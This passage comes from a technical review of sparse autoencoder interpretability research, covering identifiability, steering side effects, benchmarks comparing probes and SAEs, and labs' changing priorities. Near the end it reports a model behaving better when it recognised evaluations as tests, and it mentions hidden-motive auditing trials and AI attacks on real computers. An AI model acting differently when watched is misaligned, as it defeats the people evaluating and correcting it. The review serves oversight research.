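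For the dictionary itself to be unique, the data must also be varied enough. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem for dictionaries in which no two codes with k active features give the same activation. If two such dictionaries reconstruct a suitable set of examples perfectly, using at most k features each time, they must be identical up to order and scale. For a dictionary of m features, the set in the theorem has

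k × (number of ways to choose k features from m)²

examples. With 4,096 features and 40 active, that is more than 10¹⁹⁰. Fewer can be enough in practice. For 16 features with three active, the formula gives 940,800, but the average similarity between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones was 0.97 after training on 50,000 artificial examples. A standard SAE reached 0.63.

Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, and nobody can check every group of 40 directions. Directions in a language model may also not be nearly perpendicular, because related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness may well have similar directions. Some data can't separate the concepts under any of these conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't reliably tell them apart.

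### When the best solution is wrong

An SAE can miss the true features even if training works perfectly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimal solution for a simplified SAE and shows how that solution behaves when concepts overlap.

In a version of their example, one unit stores "sport", and a second stores "French" as positive values and "law" as negative ones. If a text has sport at strength 0.5, French at 1.0 and law at 0.8, the second unit holds 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The optimal SAE then gives sport at 0.5, French at 0.2 and law at 0, so it misses law and ranks French below sport, although French is the strongest concept in the text.

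Cui and colleagues proved that the optimal solution is unique and correct if concepts are so rare that practically no two occur together, and if no two of their directions point partly the same way. Their analysis leaves out the L1 penalty and the offsets, so it doesn't cover every SAE. In this example, no method that reads only the activation could do better than the SAE, because French at 1.0 with law at 0.8 leaves exactly the same activation as French at 0.2 without law.

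The proposed remedy uses low variation in a unit's values as a sign that the unit mixes several concepts, and gives such units less weight in the reconstruction error. It raised description scores on Pythia-160M by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This is weak evidence of better recovery, since features from random networks can also score highly.

### An identifiable autoencoder

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make repeated training give the same result. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes the TopK design in two ways. It allows negative feature strengths, so the dictionary doesn't need separate features for opposite directions. It also adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards an approximate restricted isometry condition, which has to hold only for groups of features active in pairs of real inputs. Another version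 replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

Two such SAEs provably learn nearly the same dictionary and the same strengths if both reconstruct well and satisfy the approximate condition. The proof also assumes that features occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two are always active together.

On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, the version with the five-step encoder was almost perfectly repeatable. The results on Pythia-160M were less tidy. In the table, the overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs:

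| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE (with the added penalty) | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With 40 active features in each run, an overlap of 0.40 means the runs share about 23, and 0.63 means they share about 31. Allowing negative strengths produced all the improvement. The theory's recommended penalty lowered the overlap on Pythia but raised it from 0.52 to 0.59 on an image model. The five-step encoder reconstructed best but was the least repeatable, which the researchers attribute to training that doesn't reliably reach the best solution.

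Two SAEs can have similar dictionaries and still activate different features on the same input. In the table, two runs of the ordinary TopK SAE had a dictionary similarity of 0.81 but agreed on only a little over half of the active features for a typical input.

### Learning from differences

Pairs of inputs can provide the information that single activations lack, as they did for pictures in Locatello and colleagues' work. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) subtract one text's activation from another's and train the autoencoder on the difference, without needing labels for the changes. Concepts that the two texts share cancel out, so the features have to describe only what changed.

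As with the pictures, when only colour changes within a pair, a dictionary with separate features for colour and shape uses one feature, and a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees uses two. When colour and shape both change, but by different amounts, each dictionary needs two. The first dictionary therefore uses fewer features on average, as long as some pairs differ in only one concept.

The general proof assumes that the model stores concepts linearly and that the number of concepts that change is no larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. It also assumes that the changes are varied enough that no two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together. The proof uses the number of active features, but in practice the method penalises their total strength, because a count is hard to minimise during training.

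The method was compared with other SAEs on Gemma-2-2B using the mean correlation coefficient between features and known concepts. The linear probe used the labels.

| Data | Trained on differences | Gemma Scope | TopK | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (English to French) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
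| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

As expected, the large gain was on correlated concepts that changed one at a time. For refusal the advantage over Gemma Scope was negligible, and the probe did much better than any of the unsupervised methods. The proof also requires as many features as there are changing concepts, a number that nobody knows for ordinary text. With more features, the match with the concepts dropped substantially, although steering became more accurate.

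### Do the runs have to agree?

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If features change with the seed, people have to label them again after every training run, and others can't rely on the old labels. Researchers who steer a model or try to delete knowledge from it also tend to assume that the feature they target isn't an accident of one run.

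Paulo and Belrose conclude instead from the instability that an SAE is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and they do not claim that it lists the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, combines the two positions. It recommends reporting stability across seeds and describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

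Two runs can find different features and both be correct if they choose different axes for the same information, just as resistance and current describe a circuit as completely as voltage and current do. In that case, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello go too far when they object that two runs revealing different mechanisms can't both be correct. Their objection has more force when someone concludes from an SAE that a concept is absent. If a third of the features appear in only one run out of nine, failing to find a "deception" feature in a single run is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

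Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that a low loss establishes that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well, but not that it is the only such set or that each direction corresponds to one concept. Song and colleagues answer that consistency is at least a measurable step towards establishing this. In their artificial tests, the agreement between runs rose and fell with the match to the true directions, but it could also understate that match. When an SAE had 160 features for 80 true directions, the match was 0.95 and the agreement between runs only 0.77, because the spare features differed between runs.

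Two runs can also agree on a wrong answer. They may agree because they started from the same seed, as all the Gemma Scope SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this affected some earlier comparisons between them. The loss may also cause agreement. If red things are usually square, both runs may learn a single "red square" feature because it lowers the penalty. The similarity between the two runs' features would then be 1, but their similarity to either true concept would be 0.71. Deleting the feature would be a better test, since the model would lose track of the shape as well as the colour.

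## How do the methods compare on the same concepts?

Most of the results so far come from tests designed for a single method. A direct comparison needs the same network and texts for every method, and concepts with known values. Mueller and colleagues compared probes and several kinds of SAE this way, using four concepts in artificial sentences. Larger comparisons cover hundreds of concepts, but most check one concept at a time, so they can't detect side effects on the others.

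### Four labels for every sentence

Mueller and colleagues wrote grammar rules that generated 382,459 training sentences. Each sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

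To make the task harder, the researchers added extra positive science sentences to the training data, so that the correlation between "positive" and "science" ranged from 0 to 1. The two concepts were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences, so a method that had confused them in training would score worse.

The researchers trained linear probes and ReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders on a middle layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They also trained the kind of SAE that learns from differences between pairs of texts, but on the last layer, where it worked best. For comparison, they included public SAEs trained on ordinary text, an SAE with random weights, and the networks' own activations. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), based on the best feature or the probe's output for each value of a concept, such as "past tense".

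Probes identified the concepts best, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. Their scores stayed level up to a correlation of 0.5 and then began to fall. Their advantage is unsurprising because they were the only method trained on labels. A probe is the practical choice for anyone who already knows which concept to look for.

Among the SAEs, TopK and the version trained on differences did best. The public SAEs did about as well, even though they weren't trained on these sentences. When the researchers correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead, the ranking was similar, but the public SAEs were far better than the others at finding the past tense.

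The SAE trained on differences kept a steady score even at a correlation of 1, which Mueller and colleagues say its theory predicts. But the theory assumes that no two concepts always change together, which they do at a correlation of 1. In the test sentences, a single feature for "positive science" could also correlate at about 0.7 with each concept, so a steady score doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE separated the two concepts.

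### One concept per feature, many features per concept

The SAEs' correlations were lower than the probes' because each concept was spread over many features, as the SAEs' low DCI completeness scores show. Disentanglement was high for every SAE design, meaning that most features followed only one concept. Informativeness and explicitness were also high, so a simple model could recover the concepts from all the features together. The network's own activations did worse on these measures, so the SAEs had made the concepts easier to separate.

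To count the features that represent each concept, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most designs, accuracy stopped improving much at about 10 features per concept, but for ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50. These were simple concepts in short, regular sentences, so some of the concepts people usually care about probably need more than 10 features.

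### Moving one concept moves the others

High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the feature that correlated most with each concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data, then ran the rest of the network. They used probes on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

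They defined a feature's selectivity as the size of the change in its own concept value divided by the total size of the changes in the values of all the other concepts. If steering towards "science" changes the log-odds of science by 2, and those of the seven voice, tense and sentiment values by 0.5 each, the selectivity is 2/3.5, or 0.57. The table shows the averages for two levels of correlation in the training data:

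| SAE | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it also affected other concepts. For a feature with a selectivity of 0.45, the side effects add up to 2.2 times the intended effect, or on average a quarter to a third of the intended effect on each of the seven to nine values of the other concepts. A few features did much better, with a highest selectivity of 1.29. Raising the correlation in the training data didn't consistently lower selectivity, so correlated data can't be the main cause of the side effects.

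The measure somewhat overstates the problem. A shift from present to past tense counts twice, because one value rises and the other falls. Five times the highest normal activation is also a very strong intervention, and a weaker one might have had more selective effects. Even so, a user couldn't rely on most of these features to change only the sentiment of a text.

One possible explanation is that the features interfere with one another. The researchers tested this by steering two features at once and comparing the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects, which it matched almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). But effects can be additive without being selective. If one feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3, steering both raises them by exactly the sums, 2.5 and 4, even though each feature changes both concepts.

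### Why separation scores did not predict selective steering

The MCC and DCI scores depend only on how strongly each feature is active. They don't measure the direction that the feature adds to the activation, which steering depends on.

Take a layer with two units that store two independent concepts, each either +1 or −1:

u₁ = science + positive, u₂ = positive

A feature whose strength is u₁ − u₂ follows "science" exactly and ignores sentiment, so it has perfect scores. When someone steers with it, the effect depends on its direction:

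| Direction added to (u₁, u₂) | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | +2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | +1 |

All three versions of the feature detect science equally well, but only the first changes science without changing anything else, and the third changes only sentiment. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations favours the first direction, (1, 0), because that is how the activation changes when only "science" changes. But when 10 features share a concept, only their sum has to be right, so the direction of any one of them may include something else.

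The layers after the intervention are another likely cause. Mueller and colleagues changed most features in the middle of the network and measured the effects at the end. The layers in between may use the information that a sentence is about science to predict other things about it, such as its tone.

Steering a single feature usually moved its own concept and several others as well. The expected problem was that it might have too little effect on its own concept, since each concept was spread over many features.

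### Features that detect and features that control

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features do both well. Researchers usually name features from the passages that activate them. This method finds input features, so people who use these names to choose a feature for steering will often choose the wrong kind. When Arad and colleagues filtered out features with little effect on the output, steering scores rose by a factor of two to three.

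This is strong evidence that poor steering results partly reflect poor choices of feature. When Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the output, the intended concepts moved much further, but selectivity fell slightly. They suggest that this method favours features with a large effect on the target without penalising effects on anything else.

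A feature's effect can also differ from one text to the next. Hoang and colleagues therefore recommend asking separately what a feature detects, whether it matters to the output, and whether it has the same effect in every context. Testing every feature by intervention would take a long time, so a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) proposes using a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether it will steer behaviour.

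### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were the published names of features in Gemma Scope. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it, and the Gemma models generated ordinary responses that didn't, which gave 144 training examples per concept. The test set also included difficult negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

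The benchmark has two parts. In the detection test, each method scores how strongly a text expresses the concept. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates three things from 0 to 2: how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

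score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The table shows averages over both models and both layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
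| SAE feature chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it.

An answer scores at least 1 if none of its three ratings is 0, so an average steering score of 0.165 for SAE features means that at most 17% of the answers were acceptable in all three respects. For prompting, the share was between 45% and 89%.

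The two SAE rows differ in how the feature for each concept was chosen. Choosing features by name gave an AUROC of 0.695, while using the training examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept gave 0.917. So the SAEs had usually learned a feature that could detect the concept, but it wasn't the one with that name. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results. However, choosing better detectors didn't improve steering, as one would expect if the features that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control it.

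Linear probes, by contrast, were among the best detectors but steered worse than even the SAEs. The two-unit example suggests why a good direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for steering. To detect "science", a probe learns weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second unit removes the influence of sentiment. Adding that direction to the activation also lowers "positive", whereas adding the difference in means, (2, 0), changes only "science".

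We learn less about the network from the detection results than from the steering results. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, because texts written by a language model to include a concept tend to use predictable words. The small differences between the best methods on these texts are weak evidence about which would best detect a concept that isn't obvious from the words.

### Harder tests of detection

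Probes might lose their advantage when labelled data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 data sets, under four difficult conditions: few examples, rare concepts, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. An SAE might help in these conditions because a classifier that chooses among a few meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong than one that can combine thousands of neurons.

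SAE-based classifiers performed best on some data sets, but with so many data sets, almost any extra method will come out ahead on a few by luck. The researchers therefore compared a toolkit of ordinary classifiers with one that also included SAE-based classifiers, and picked a method from each without looking at the test results. Adding the SAE-based classifiers brought no consistent improvement. This test is stricter than counting how often each method performs best, and closer to the choice a user has to make.

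Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion with a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), they trained detectors for harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of request. Ordinary linear probes generalised very well, while probes that used a few SAE features did worse. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had expected the reverse, because they thought a detector made of readable parts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They report similarly poor results when using SAEs for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

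*SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, mainly compares SAEs with one another. It evaluates more than 200 of them on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and support unlearning. SAEs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity weren't reliably better at the practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, scored slightly worse on the usual measures but separated concepts much better. This weakens the case for choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error, though Chanin audited the benchmark and found that some of its measures are doubtful too.

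### Better names, better steering

Since AxBench took its concepts from automatically generated names, better names might improve the SAEs' results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users had already tagged each post with topics such as "baseball". They worked in four steps:

1. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active.
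2. They measured how well that share predicted each tag, using a version of the F1 score that allows a fair comparison between common and rare tags.
3. They discarded tags with few posts, and features with little estimated effect on the output.
4. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features and scored the answers with AxBench's method. On several forums, the features did about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA result, but not as well as prompting. Features picked at random with their original names did about as badly as in AxBench, so the new result doesn't come from a more lenient set-up.

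The comparison with LoRA is weaker because the two sets of scores are for different concepts. "Baseball" is probably easier to add to an answer than many of the feature names in AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on the new concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the 50 best matches, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the full list of names. Their result is good evidence that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE will have one for a concept chosen in advance.

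Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. This is surprising given the work of Arad and colleagues, and suggests that the method worked mainly because the labelled posts gave the features accurate names. Needing labelled data to find out what the features mean also removes part of the appeal of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model, and recommend it more for checking names in research than for use in products.

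SAEs have done better when the aim is to weaken a concept. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on five data sets. Activations differed more clearly between concepts in SAE features than in neurons. When the researchers partly suppressed units instead of switching them off, they removed concepts more precisely with SAE features than with neurons. The most careful method reduces a unit's activation according to how likely that activation is to come from the unwanted concept. It removed concepts effectively with the smallest rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These results don't show whether a direction from a probe or a difference in means would have done as well as SAE features.

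### Concepts that nobody thought to label

All these comparisons start with a list of concepts, so they don't test whether an unsupervised method can find concepts nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to use one. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs useful for this kind of discovery, despite their own negative results.

The advantage lies much more in suggesting concepts than in saving the cost of labels. According to Wu and colleagues, each of their generated examples cost less than $0.00006. At 144 examples per concept, labelled texts would cost less than one cent for one concept and less than $140 for 16,000. Training a detector therefore costs little once someone has named a concept that a language model can write about.

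SAEs and supervised methods can work together. AxBench partly combined them by training the supervised methods on concepts from a list of SAE features. An SAE can suggest that a model has a feature for, say, flattery. A researcher can then generate examples of flattery, train a probe or compute a difference in means, and test the result on new text. This process also guards against errors in the name given to the SAE feature.

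Discovery is harder to measure than detection. One fair test would give auditors models with hidden properties and compare how often the auditors find those properties using an SAE, neuron descriptions, an NLA, or the model's answers. The trial with the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 was a test of this kind.

### The comparison still missing

None of these comparisons includes a model with built-in concept units. Steerling-8B's steering scores are not directly comparable with those in AxBench, although both use a scale from 0 to 2. Steerling's score of 1.07 measures only how strongly a text expresses the concept, while AxBench's scores combine that with fluency and how well the text follows instructions. The models, concepts and prompts also differ.

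The released weights of Steerling make a direct test possible. Researchers could train probes and SAEs on the hidden state just before its concept layer, then compare them with the named units on the same new texts. For the result to be informative, the test would need several things that the existing contests have only separately:

- People, or at least a different language model, would have to label the texts, because Steerling learned from labels that trace back to Mistral-Small.
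- Each text would need labels for several concepts, including unusual combinations, so that a unit for "law" couldn't score well by detecting "politics".
- Steering would have to produce equally fluent text with every method, and the researchers would measure changes in the other concepts as well as in the intended one.
- Some of the concepts should be missing from Steerling's list, since probes can learn new concepts from a few examples and the named units can't.

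Comparing the named units with probes and SAEs on Steerling alone would not show whether it is worth building the concepts in. Training on concept labels may have organised Steerling's hidden state in a way that also helps probes and SAEs, so a probe might match the named units only because of that training. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to run the probes and SAEs on an otherwise identical model trained without the concept layer. If the probes and SAEs did as well there, labelling billions of chunks of text before training would have gained little for concepts that people can label later.

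### How two laboratories responded

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues describe this as working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measuring progress on a concrete task. They prefer the simplest method that works.

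Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged new designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight, they consider relying on this measure a serious tactical mistake, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for an SAE's usefulness. They learned far more from practical tests such as detecting harmful requests.

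They illustrate the approach they now favour with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers needed one useful direction for this, not a complete dictionary of the model's concepts.

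One commenter on the announcement objected that the most important scientific discoveries come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would be useful. Nanda and colleagues don't claim that ambitious reverse-engineering should stop, and they accept exploratory work as long as researchers regularly check it against a concrete task. The negative results support these checks more clearly than they support abandoning ambitious reverse-engineering. They show that SAEs did worse than simpler tools on particular tasks, but a better way of decomposing activations might match or beat those tools.

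Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

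Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than the performance of any one method. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text reveals less. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers, have also created a need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's change is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than DeepMind's, but it increases the demand for methods that can reliably read particular concepts from activations.
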